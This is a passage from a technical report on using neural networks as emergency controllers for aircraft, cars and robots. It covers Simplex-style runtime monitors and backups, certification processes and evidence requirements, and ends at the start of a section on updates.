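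The simulated F-18 was also undamaged. Recovering it from an unfamiliar spin is a real achievement, but it does not test the main argument for learned control, which is about machines that no longer match their models. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) goes a little further by randomly varying the aircraft's mass, its aerodynamics and the wind over 120 million training steps. This prepares a network for an aircraft that differs somewhat from the model, but a jammed or missing control surface is a much bigger change.

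That study also used sliding-mode feedback, a conventional control method, which was fully active whenever the aircraft was more than about three degrees from its target angles. The network dominated only within that range. The conventional method was therefore at least partly controlling the aircraft during the spin, so the recovery is evidence for the two methods combined.

Two studies from 2026 apply reinforcement learning to jet trainers. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* describes a network that trained on randomly chosen stalls and spins, with no conventional controller to guide or restrict it. Control engineers and experts on the aircraft then assessed it in a simulator. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* applies the method to the task that Auto GCAS performs, as part of Turkish Aerospace's work on its Hurjet trainer.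 The company supplied the simulator and the flight model, and the experts were its employees. Expert opinion is useful for spotting manoeuvres that no pilot would accept, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. In ground-collision avoidance, a learned system also has to compete with Auto GCAS, a programmed system that has already saved more than a dozen pilots.

One argument for learned control in emergency driving is speed. A conventional planner must repeatedly predict where the car will go and search for the best path, all within a fraction of a second. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that engineers simplify the planner's model of the car to save time, which makes it less accurate near the limits of tyre grip, where emergency swerves take place. A neural network does the slow computation during training,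 so it can then react almost at once.

That study also tested its network outside its training. The network had learned to overtake race cars, and the researchers then tested it against oncoming ones. A car travelling 5 metres per second faster than the one ahead closes a 40-metre gap in eight seconds, while two cars approaching each other at 40 metres per second each close it in half a second. The study reports success in avoiding collisions, which is better evidence of flexibility than another overtaking test would be. But the oncoming cars still obeyed the same physics, and the network's own car was undamaged.

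A swerve that misses the obstacle can still end in a crash if it makes the car spin. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) therefore describes a network trained with a boundary around the car's safe set that accounts for both the distance to the obstacle and the car's stability. This boundary is only as accurate as the vehicle model it is based on, so a burst tyre or a patch of ice would shift the real boundary without changing the learned one.

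## How can a programmed fallback be put around a learned controller?

The collision-avoidance network in the last of these studies learned a boundary around its safe set. Engineers can also calculate such a boundary and write software to enforce it. The network then controls the machine as long as a simple backup could still rescue it, and the backup takes over just before a rescue becomes impossible. This arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a controller's commands during operation and replacing the unsafe ones.

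Simplex has three main parts:

- **A high-performance controller** does the normal work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- **A trusted backup** does something simpler, such as braking to a stop.
- **A monitor** decides from moment to moment which of the two controls the machine.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that engineers originally wanted a safe way to test new controllers on safety-critical machines. Hobbs and colleagues report that the standards body ASTM has since published a standard for using runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. The high-performance controller can also be a person, such as a pilot protected by Auto GCAS.

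### Constraint set and safe set

The monitor must check whether the machine can stay within its limits, as well as whether it is within them now. Hobbs and colleagues define the constraint set as all the states in which the machine is currently within its limits, such as those where a car has not hit anything. The safe set is the smaller group of states from which the machine can still stay within those limits.

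The safe set depends on both the machine and the backup. Better brakes make the set larger, and a backup that can steer as well as brake may be able to rescue a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop.

For a car that can only brake, with a stationary obstacle ahead, the safe set has a simple formula. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration *a*, the car is in the safe set if:

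distance to obstacle ≥ *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 37 metres to stop, 4 metres before the brakes act and 33 metres while braking. If the monitor triggered braking only when the obstacle was 10 metres away, the car would still be in the constraint set at that moment, but it would hit the obstacle at about 65 km/h.

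The monitor also has to predict at least one step ahead, because a bad command can carry the machine out of the safe set before the next check. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, a car moving at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch to the fallback at 39 metres rather than 37.

Few machines have such a simple formula. Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance and store it, but this becomes impractical for complicated machines. They can instead simulate the backup's path during operation and check that it ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill or, for an aircraft, a circle clear of obstacles. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its errors tend to grow with the length of the path.

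### What caution costs

The figure of 37 metres assumes good brakes, a dry road and an exact distance reading. Suppose instead that the car may brake at only 4 m/s² and that the reading may be 5 metres too long:

| | Good conditions | Cautious assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the brakes act | 4 m | 4 m |
| Braking distance | 33 m | 50 m |
| Allowance for the reading | 0 m | 5 m |
| Switch to the backup at | 37 m | 59 m |

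If the monitor used the 37-metre figure when both cautious assumptions were true, the car would hit the obstacle at about 47 km/h. But in good conditions, the extra 22 metres make the monitor brake about a second earlier than necessary, perhaps when the network was about to steer round the obstacle.

Cautious assumptions can also slow the car. If its sensors reach only 37 metres ahead, it may drive at 72 km/h under the optimistic assumptions but only about 55 km/h under the cautious ones. Better information reduces this loss of speed, since a monitor that can reliably detect a dry road does not have to allow for a wet one.

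How cautious a fallback should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, for which false alarms must be very rare, with lift doors. Lift doors cause little trouble when they reopen unnecessarily, but they can injure a person they fail to detect.

### Adjusting the command instead of switching

A Simplex monitor leaves the network in control until the machine reaches the boundary, then gives the backup full control. A command filter intervenes more gradually, at each moment choosing the permitted command closest to the network's.

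To decide what to permit, engineers define a margin *h*, which is zero at the edge of the safe set. For the braking car, leaving out the delay, *h* is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. A common rule lets the margin shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

The constant *k* sets how late and how sharply the filter acts. As the car moves, the distance falls at speed *v*, while the braking distance changes with the car's acceleration. Working this through turns the rule into a limit on acceleration:

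highest permitted acceleration = *a* × (*k* × *h* ÷ *v* − 1)

At 20 metres per second, with *a* at 6 m/s² and *k* at 1 per second, the filter and a Simplex switch compare as follows:

| Margin left | Filter | Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Permits acceleration up to 6 m/s² | Does nothing |
| 20 m | Permits a steady speed but no acceleration | Does nothing |
| 10 m | Requires braking of at least 3 m/s² | Does nothing |
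| 0 m | Requires full braking at 6 m/s² | Brakes fully at 6 m/s² |

The filter is gentler but starts to interfere earlier. Doubling *k* would halve the margin at which each limit applies and make the response more abrupt.

Sources disagree somewhat on how smooth filters are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues recommend them to avoid rapid switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) warns that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn a filter's limits on and off repeatedly, which wears out the machinery. Both can be right, because a filter that is smooth with exact measurements may jitter with noisy ones. Jäger and colleagues add that for some machines the filter has to solve a hard optimisation problem in every control cycle and may not find an answer in time.

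Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. But averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If the network steers left of a tree and the backup steers right, the blended command may steer the vehicle straight into it.

### Retraining the network while the backup drives

In the original Simplex design, the backup kept control until a person re-enabled the main controller. This is reasonable after an emergency landing but impractical for a delivery robot that makes occasional mistakes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that retrains the network while the backup is in control, then returns control to the network.

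During retraining, the network still outputs commands, but the machine does not carry them out. Software simulates where each command would have taken the machine a moment later, and heavily penalizes any that would have taken it outside the safe set.

Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. When the rover was moving at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the backup took over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The backup gave control back only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. Without this gap between the two limits, control could pass back and forth many times a second.

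The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which allowed about 71,000 updates to the network. The team then ran the old and new networks without the backup from the same 1,000 starting positions:

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Would have triggered the backup | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These updates helped more than three million extra steps of ordinary training, probably in part because they focused on places where the network had got into difficulty. However, the obstacles stayed in the same positions throughout training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller in unfamiliar surroundings.

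Reducing the number of takeovers matters even with a good backup. Suppose the backup fails once in every 1,000 takeovers. At 100 takeovers per 1,000 runs, it would fail 100 times in a million runs. Cutting takeovers to eight per 1,000 runs would reduce that to eight failures. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

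Phan and colleagues also found that a backup can spoil a network's training by hiding its mistakes. They trained networks to balance a pole. In one version, software replaced each unsafe command with a safe one, and the network learned only from the replacement. Networks trained this way issued an unsafe command in all 1,000 test runs. When the training instead included the unsafe commands and penalised them heavily, the networks issued none.

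Retraining the network in service is a form of online adaptation, but the safety argument still holds because it does not depend on the network. A bad update could still make takeovers more frequent, so a cautious operator might save the recordings, retrain the network elsewhere and test it before installing it.

### Checking every plan instead of trusting the backup

Proving in advance that a backup will work from every state in its safe set is difficult for anything much more complicated than braking. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with a check of each plan during operation:

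1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup produces a complete plan that starts with this command and ends in a state that stays safe, such as a car stopped at the roadside.
3. A checker simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and the machine carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or comes too late, the machine continues with the last plan that passed.

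The machine provably always has a safe plan, because it starts with one and the checker replaces it only with another safe plan. The backup can therefore be a neural network, even one that makes mistakes. If the backup fails to find a good plan, the machine may stop or circle unnecessarily, but it will not crash as long as the checker is right.

A checker that rejected every new plan would be just as safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller keeps control throughout under three conditions: it never issues an unrecoverable command, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

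They tested the method on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards the opposite side, so that their straight paths met in the middle. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers mainly had encounters between two aircraft in mind. With the checker, the aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart:

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with the checker |
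|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

In the four-aircraft case, the networks alone were already safe but pushed the aircraft far off course. Adding the checker let the aircraft fly much straighter.

A margin of half a foot in the last row would mean little in real flight. The same equations both predicted the aircraft's paths and moved the aircraft, so the predictions had no source of error. A real system would need a buffer, or would need to calculate every position that wind and measurement errors could lead to. Mehmood and colleagues did this calculation for seven simple robots in about two milliseconds on a laptop, but a model of 15 F-16s has 240 variables and is much harder to analyse this way.

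With Black-Box Simplex, engineers need to trust the checker and the model of the machine it uses, but they no longer need to trust the backup.

### Separating the network from the backup

Neural networks usually run on large, general-purpose software that can respond late or let an attacker in. To protect the backup from these problems, Nesti and colleagues split one computer into two isolated parts. The network ran in the part with internet access. The monitor and backup ran in the other part, which had no internet access and was the only one that could control the motors.

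The researchers tested this on a rover driving along a corridor. The monitor measured distances with LiDAR, a laser scanner, not the camera. It lowered the rover's speed limit in steps as an obstacle came closer, then stopped the rover. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between LiDAR scans. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without hitting anything.

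These demonstrations show that the parts work together on real hardware, but there were too few to estimate a failure rate. The rover was also slow. In 100 milliseconds, it moves 10 centimetres at its normal top speed of 1 metre per second, while a car at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres.

The separation also made the rover harder to build. Nesti and colleagues had to divide the sensors and connections between the two parts and redesign the arrangement several times. Both parts still shared one circuit board and one LiDAR, so a single fault could disable both.

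### When the physical model is wrong

In another experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a motor to keep a pendulum upright. They left out the one-step prediction because the computer had only four milliseconds for each control cycle. Nothing went wrong in their tests, but they acknowledge that the guarantee of stability requires the prediction.

Jäger and colleagues measured how much the length of the prediction matters. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. One of its two backups drove at 1 metre per second and could recover from a wider range of positions. The other drove at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovered sooner. The monitor could start a rescue with the slower backup and then switch to the faster one.

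The team calculated in advance where each backup could recover the robot on bends of different sharpness, which took a laptop about 100 minutes per backup. In operation, the monitor only had to account for the bends just ahead, so it could be less cautious than if any bend were possible. Its decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

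To test the monitor, the team injected faults into the main controller, for instance by reversing its turning commands. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety calculation, looking one step ahead always kept the robot within the limit. The real robot needed a much longer prediction:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation, matching simulation | Largest deviation, real robot |
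|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds (one step) | 0.98 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | Not tested | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | Not tested | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | Not tested | 0.68 m |

The calculation was correct for the modelled robot, but the model left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. The team compensated by making the system look further ahead, so that it switched to the backup earlier. They found the right look-ahead time by experiment, so the mathematical guarantee does not cover it, and a more slippery surface might require a longer one.

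Using two backups instead of one brought a small benefit and a new risk. With both backups in the matching simulation, the monitor could let the robot stray 0.44 metres on average before taking over, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the backups on their own. But in tests on the real robot with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, the robot stayed within the limit with either backup alone and exceeded it with both. Each extra backup adds transitions that engineers have to check.

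Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot around an outdoor track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path. Excluding activations at the start and end of the track, the monitor stepped in about once per run, for no more than 1.05 seconds.

A wrong model is a particular problem in the emergencies where the case for learned control is strongest. If a wing is damaged, the monitor's safe set still describes an intact aircraft. The monitor might take control from a network that is keeping the aircraft in the air and give it to a backup that cannot. It might also switch too late, because the damaged aircraft needs more height to recover than the model predicts.

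### When the monitor does not see the obstacle

The braking formula works only for obstacles on the monitor's list. If that list comes from the same network that drives the car, and the network misses a parked lorry, the monitor will treat the road as clear.

One answer is to give the monitor its own, simpler way of detecting obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which looks for objects in LiDAR data using geometry alone. It does not identify them, but it is guaranteed to detect an object if:

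height of object ≥ *k* × distance + *b*

The values of *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the software. The further away an object is, the taller it has to be for the monitor to be certain to detect it, so the guarantee holds only up to a certain speed. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The monitor is certain to detect an object half a metre tall from 40 metres away, and with the good brakes in the earlier example, the car could drive at about 75 km/h and still stop in time. For an object 30 centimetres tall, the distance falls to 20 metres and the speed to about 52 km/h.

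Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. To imitate a network that had missed an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. There were ten runs of each combination:

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Crashed in every run | Finished 10 of 10 |
| With the LiDAR monitor | No crashes, but never finished | Finished 1 of 10 |
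| With the LiDAR monitor and the network's lane detection | No crashes, but never finished | Finished 7 of 10 |

The basic monitor braked for almost anything nearby because it had no information about where the lanes were. The new version gets lane positions from the network, and when an object is in the next lane, it only eases off the accelerator. Ten runs without a crash are weak evidence by themselves, so the case for safety depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions.

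Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified learned information. Bansal and colleagues argue that a monitor can use such information if it does not come from the function being guarded or from anything that function depends on. They say lane detection qualifies because obstacle detection does not use it. They also point out that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous whether or not the monitor uses lane detection.

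This argument is weaker when one network produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data, as in the paper's experiment. Fog or a fault in a shared part of the network could affect both lane and obstacle detection. According to the paper's calculation, the new design can be riskier than the basic monitor when both outputs are wrong, because a misplaced lane line can make the monitor ignore an object straight ahead.

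In a separate simulation, the safety software alerted the planner to the missed obstacle before overriding it, so that the planner could search for a way around the obstacle. The car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. The alert helped only if the planner changed lanes early enough.

All these results assume that the sensors work and obstacles do not move. A second detector can have the same blind spot as the main one. The woman under the Cruise robotaxi was too close for its lasers to detect her properly, so a monitor that used the same lasers might have missed her too.

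Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software attach a confidence level to its output, and label the output "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was designed for. A monitor could then treat an unknown object as an obstacle. This would catch some errors but cause more false stops, and it would miss errors that a network makes with high confidence.

### When no safe state is within reach

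The proof for Black-Box Simplex assumes that the machine already has a safe plan, but a sudden event can make that plan unsafe. If another car pulls in 20 metres ahead and brakes hard, a car that needs 37 metres to stop may have left the safe set before its monitor can act.

Engineers can allow for such events by assuming the worst about everyone nearby, but this becomes impractical. If a child might step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, a car with the same brakes and delay could drive at no more than about 35 km/h. If parked cars lined the road, it would have to keep to that speed for the whole street.

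Some machines have very weak backups. Phan and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. It cannot take insulin back after an overdose, so its backup can only turn off the pump. The monitor therefore has to predict how the patient's body will respond and block a dangerous dose before it is given.

An aircraft can also face several dangers at once, such as the ground below, another aircraft ahead and a no-fly zone to one side. If each danger has its own backup, the backups may recommend different manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues explain that NASA's EVAA, the software behind the light-aircraft system tested over Van Nuys, deals with the most urgent threat first, as a pilot would. It may therefore steer the aircraft into the no-fly zone to avoid the ground. A single backup that accounted for every danger together could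 find a better escape, but would cost more to develop.

In the rover and driving experiments, the backup could make the vehicle safe by stopping it, because nothing was coming from behind. On a motorway, the backup may have to cross two lanes and find space on the hard shoulder, which is too complicated for a simple braking rule. With Black-Box Simplex, a network could search for a route to the shoulder while written code checked each plan, with a stop in the lane as the last resort. The checker would still need to detect the traffic behind and predict how it would move.

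## What would have to be shown before a learned system took the emergency role?

A checker can reject a network's bad plans, but someone must still decide whether the network and checker together are good enough to put into service. European law and international standards now cover in some detail how to develop such a network, but they give much less detail on how reliable it must be in an emergency.

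### What the rules ask

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers products such as factory robots, while cars and aircraft mostly come under other laws. Manufacturers must follow it from 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a maker of industrial safety equipment. A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. Two of them cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning for safety functions.

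The regulation does not define that phrase. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that it could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also frozen models, whose parameters changed during training but no longer do. Most machine-learning systems in service are frozen, so the definition determines whether most of them need outside assessment. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a cautious manufacturer would plan for the assessment.

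The EU's AI Act is also binding, but its main requirements for AI in products do not apply until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, set that date and rewrote the definition of a safety component. The term now means a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A part fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. An emergency fallback plainly qualifies, unlike features that serve only convenience or user assistance.

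Most of the Act's requirements apply to cars, aircraft and, since July, machinery only through the laws of each sector. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 and take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules. The Act applies directly to some other products, such as medical devices. As adopted in 2024, it allows these products to keep learning after sale, and changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment.

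The amended Act also has a grace period. If a company sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives the company a reason to keep an old network, even if a retrained one would be safer.

EASA, the EU aviation regulator, issued its first guidance on machine learning in April 2021. It covered only systems that assist a human, which EASA calls Level 1. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) places a fully autonomous landing at Level 2 or 3, so a fallback for an unconscious pilot would need more than the Level 1 guidance. EASA extended its guidance to Level 2 in 2024, still for models that engineers freeze before approval. Grosvenor and colleagues, writing in November 2026, list the regulators' texts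 as concept papers and roadmaps, which are not binding.

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing a process standard for aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. In 2021 they expected to publish it by the end of 2022. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the new target. Grosvenor and colleagues still described it as in development in November 2026. The draft covers models trained in advance on labelled examples. EUROCAE lists a separate paper on the gaps for reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027, so developers of a spin-recovery network trained by trial and error would have little guidance before then.

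ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles published in December 2024, covers training data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in service. For machines in general, the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes the risks of using AI in a safety function and methods for controlling them, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

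| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Frozen model | Online adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Law, mandatory from 20 January 2027 | Permitted, but possibly with outside assessment | Permitted with outside assessment |
| AI Act | Law, product rules from 2 August 2028 | Permitted | Permitted, with planned changes described in advance |
| EASA guidance | Guidance | Covered up to Level 2 | Not covered |
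| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Covered | Not covered |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | Covered | Maker has to justify it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, voluntary | Covered | Maker has to justify it |

### The W-shaped process

Engineers traditionally develop aircraft systems using a V-shaped process. They break the requirements down on the left, write the code at the bottom and test each level on the way up the right. A neural network's behaviour comes from its training data, so reviewing the code reveals little about what the network will do. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, therefore added a second V for data and training, making the process W-shaped.

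Balduzzi and colleagues, who worked at Daedalean, tried the process with the FAA on a system that guides light aircraft towards a runway by camera. The FAA released their study on 23 May 2022, according to AVweb (2022), and it does not represent FAA policy. One network finds the runway in the image. A second describes the runway's outline with six numbers, from which ordinary code calculates the aircraft's position. A filter then smooths the results. The steps of the W are:

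1. **Set the requirements.** Engineers define the task and its limits. The landing system needed daylight, at least 4 km of visibility and a marked, hard-surfaced runway between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles away.
2. **Manage the data.** They collect labelled images that represent those conditions and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. **Plan the training.** They choose the types of network to try, the measure of error and the target before they see any results.
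4. **Train the model.** They fit candidates to the training set and compare them on the validation set. Repeated comparisons gradually turn the validation set into training data, so the developers must not see the test set.
5. **Verify the trained model.** They measure its errors on the test set and look for patterns. Daedalean also blurred parts of images, and found that the network relied mostly on the runway and horizon.
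6. **Move it to the aircraft's computer.** Converting the network for different hardware can change its calculations.
7. **Verify it again.** They repeat the tests on that computer, check its speed and test the network with the software around it.
8. **Check the data and training independently.** Reviewers confirm that nobody trained on the test set and that the data covered the required conditions.
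9. **Verify the requirements.** Engineers test the complete system against the requirements from the first step.

#### What the statistics guarantee

The purpose of all this is a statistical guarantee of the form:

average error on new images ≤ average error on test images + *ε*

The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, and quadrupling the number of test images halves the margin *ε*. In the study's example, a million images would determine the average error to within about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the typical error the network predicts.

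Daedalean did not have a million test images, so Balduzzi and colleagues assumed, "optimistically" in their word, that a million would give the same results as their smaller validation set. They also left out one runway where the errors were biased.

The guarantee also applies to the average error, while accidents come from rare, large errors. The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but the study found that they departed from it, mostly at the extremes.

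At six images a second, a million images amount to about 46 hours of flying, or roughly 1,850 approaches if each takes 90 seconds. Images from the same approach are not independent tests, so *n* in the 3/*n* rule is the number of approaches. Even if every approach succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate could be no lower than about one in 600 approaches.

Above all, the guarantee requires the test images to be a random sample of the conditions in which the system will be used. To check its data, Daedalean divided three measures of the aircraft's position into ten bands each. About 700 of the 1,000 possible combinations contained at least one image. The empty ones were mostly situations too dangerous to fly in just to collect data, and an emergency system is more likely than any other to have to operate in them.

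#### What happened in the air

In March 2021 the system flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA staff on board. It worked on most of them, including three approaches in strong sun glare to a runway that was not in its training data. On two approaches to another such runway, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. Its estimated uncertainty was very high, and it gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.

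On one landing approach, the distances and heights were slightly wrong because an ordinary database had the wrong runway width. The W-shaped process alone would not catch that error, because it concerns the network and its data.

The software meant to detect unfamiliar images was unfinished, so Daedalean switched it off for the flights. In later tests on recorded images, it distinguished runways from objects that the first network had mistaken for runways, with precision and recall (two standard measures of accuracy) both above 96 per cent. The aircraft's computer was also a development model that did not meet certification standards, so steps 6 and 7 remained incomplete.

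The study still shows that engineers can trace a learned component from requirements to flight and find the gaps in its data. But it tested the network as an aid to a pilot who could see the runway. In that role, the study classes wrong guidance without warning as a "major" hazard, because the pilot will notice and correct the approach. For a fully autonomous landing, it classes the same error as "catastrophic", two levels higher, and calls for an independent monitor. The autonomous case was only an example, outside the study's scope.

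### A worked case: pulling over for an unconscious driver

Suppose a carmaker wants a neural network to steer a car to the hard shoulder when the driver has passed out. The car already has a programmed fallback that stops it in its lane. The UN rules on unresponsive drivers govern the warnings and the stop, but they do not specify what evidence would justify trusting a network with the steering. A specification might look like this, with invented figures:

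| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Demand | The driver cannot take back control, whether or not the car detects it |
| Operating conditions | Motorways with a hard shoulder, up to 130 km/h, without snow or fog |
| Failures | At most 1 in 200 demands, counting missed collapses and crashes on the way to the shoulder |
| False takeovers | At most 1 per million driving hours |
| Unseen faults | The car passes a test set that its developers have never seen |
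| Unfamiliar inputs | The car detects them and uses the backup |
| Backup | A programmed stop in the lane, run by a separate computer |
| Updates | The model stays frozen, and each new version goes through all the tests again |

If drivers pass out once per million driving hours, and a million cars with the function are each driven 300 hours a year, the function will be needed about 300 times a year across the fleet.

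#### Counting the demands

The definition of a demand has to depend on the driver's condition. If the carmaker counted only the occasions when the system activated, the record would omit any collapse that the camera missed. The pedal at Waterfall never triggered on the day of the crash, so that method would have counted no failure.

Cars with programmed stops can already record each activation, and the carmaker can find out afterwards what happened to the driver. Collapses that the system missed are harder to find, because the carmaker would have to compare its data with hospital and police records, and would still miss some cases.

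#### Matching the data to the conditions

The car needs a way to check that each operating condition is met. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such conditions into an explicit contract between the network and the rest of the system, along with what the network should deliver when they are met.

Ordinary driving supplies plenty of data on traffic, light and rain. But if each condition is divided into ten bands, five conditions give 100,000 combinations. Many of these will have no data, particularly those that involve an unconscious person. A driver may slump against the wheel or press the accelerator, and nobody can ethically collect thousands of real examples. Actors and crash-test dummies can imitate some postures on a test track, but not the full range of seizures and faints.

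#### Showing the failure rate

The target of 1 in 200 comes from comparing the network with the programmed stop. The earlier example assumed a 2 per cent chance of being hit after stopping in the lane and a 0.2 per cent chance on the shoulder. If the network fails in 0.5 per cent of demands, its total risk is about 0.7 per cent. It would then prevent about four more crashes a year across the fleet than the programmed stop, even if the programmed stop never missed a collapse.

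By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 200 takes 600 demands without a failure, or two years of driving by the whole fleet. The carmaker cannot have this record before release. It can run 600 simulated collapses in an afternoon, but they are adequate evidence only if the simulator misrepresents well under 0.5 per cent of real collapses. Showing that the simulator's error rate is even as low as 0.5 per cent would mean reproducing about 600 recorded collapses without a serious mismatch, and the fleet would need two years to record that many.

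Engineers can collect those recordings without relying on the network for anyone's safety. The programmed fallback keeps control while the network runs in the background and plans a route to the shoulder that the car does not follow. After two years, engineers would have about 600 real emergencies, minus any that the car missed, with a plan to examine for each. They would still have to simulate how other drivers would have reacted to the planned lane changes. Several carmakers could shorten the wait by pooling their records.

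#### Limiting false takeovers

Written code should keep the network from steering until the full sequence of warnings has passed without a response. Then a fault in the network cannot start a takeover by itself.

The rate of false takeovers is the easiest requirement to test. Three million hours of driving without one would be enough. The fleet drives that many hours in less than four days, but the test would have to last through different seasons. Someone also has to check whether each takeover was false, because a driver who ignored every warning may have been asleep, in which case the takeover was justified.

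The harm per false takeover is much harder to measure. If one in 1,000 caused a crash, the permitted 300 a year would cause 0.3 crashes, far fewer than the four prevented. But confirming the one-in-1,000 rate would take about 3,000 harmless false takeovers, or ten years at the permitted number. Trials with alert volunteers on a test track could at least show how quickly people cancel the manoeuvre.

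#### Testing faults that the developers have not seen

A separate team should write the fault tests and keep them secret. The tests might include a burst tyre, mud on one camera, a broken-down lorry on the shoulder, and a map that shows a hard shoulder where there is now a traffic lane. Whole types of fault should be left out of the training data, because a 51st burst tyre doesn't test how a network trained on 50 of them handles an unseen fault.

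If the car handles all 60 independently chosen fault types, the 3/*n* rule suggests it would fail on no more than about 5 per cent of the types this team might think of. The team can gather this evidence now, but it does not cover faults that nobody on the team would imagine. Each test also works only once, because when developers learn why the car failed and retrain it, that fault becomes part of the training data and the team has to invent another.

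#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input detector can wrongly reject a familiar scene or wrongly accept an unfamiliar one. A wrong rejection triggers the programmed stop in lane, which raises the risk of a crash from 0.7 to 2 per cent, an increase of 1.3 percentage points. A wrong acceptance lets the network drive in a scene where it may steer badly. If that ends in a crash 20 per cent of the time, the risk is 18 points higher than if the car had stopped. Avoiding one wrong acceptance would then justify up to about 14 wrong rejections.

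Daedalean chose its detector's setting by maximising precision multiplied by recall, which does not account for how much harm each kind of error would do. That is reasonable for a prototype, but the car needs a setting that makes the detector trigger more readily.

The carmaker can produce examples of fog, glare or a dirty lens and measure how often the detector recognises each, but it cannot do this for conditions that nobody has thought to test.

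#### Keeping the backup usable

The backup needs its own computer, power supply and way of detecting obstacles. Engineers can test it now by crashing the network's computer, freezing its output or making it send erratic steering commands.

The backup must also work at every moment of the manoeuvre, which is a harder requirement. If the network fails when the car is halfway across a lane marking, the instruction "stop in your lane" is ambiguous. The backup would need a stored plan for finishing or reversing the lane change, and the car would need to have checked that plan before starting to move over. Track tests can cover many of these moments, but they cannot prove that heavy spray or a power fault will never disable both systems together.

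#### Controlling updates

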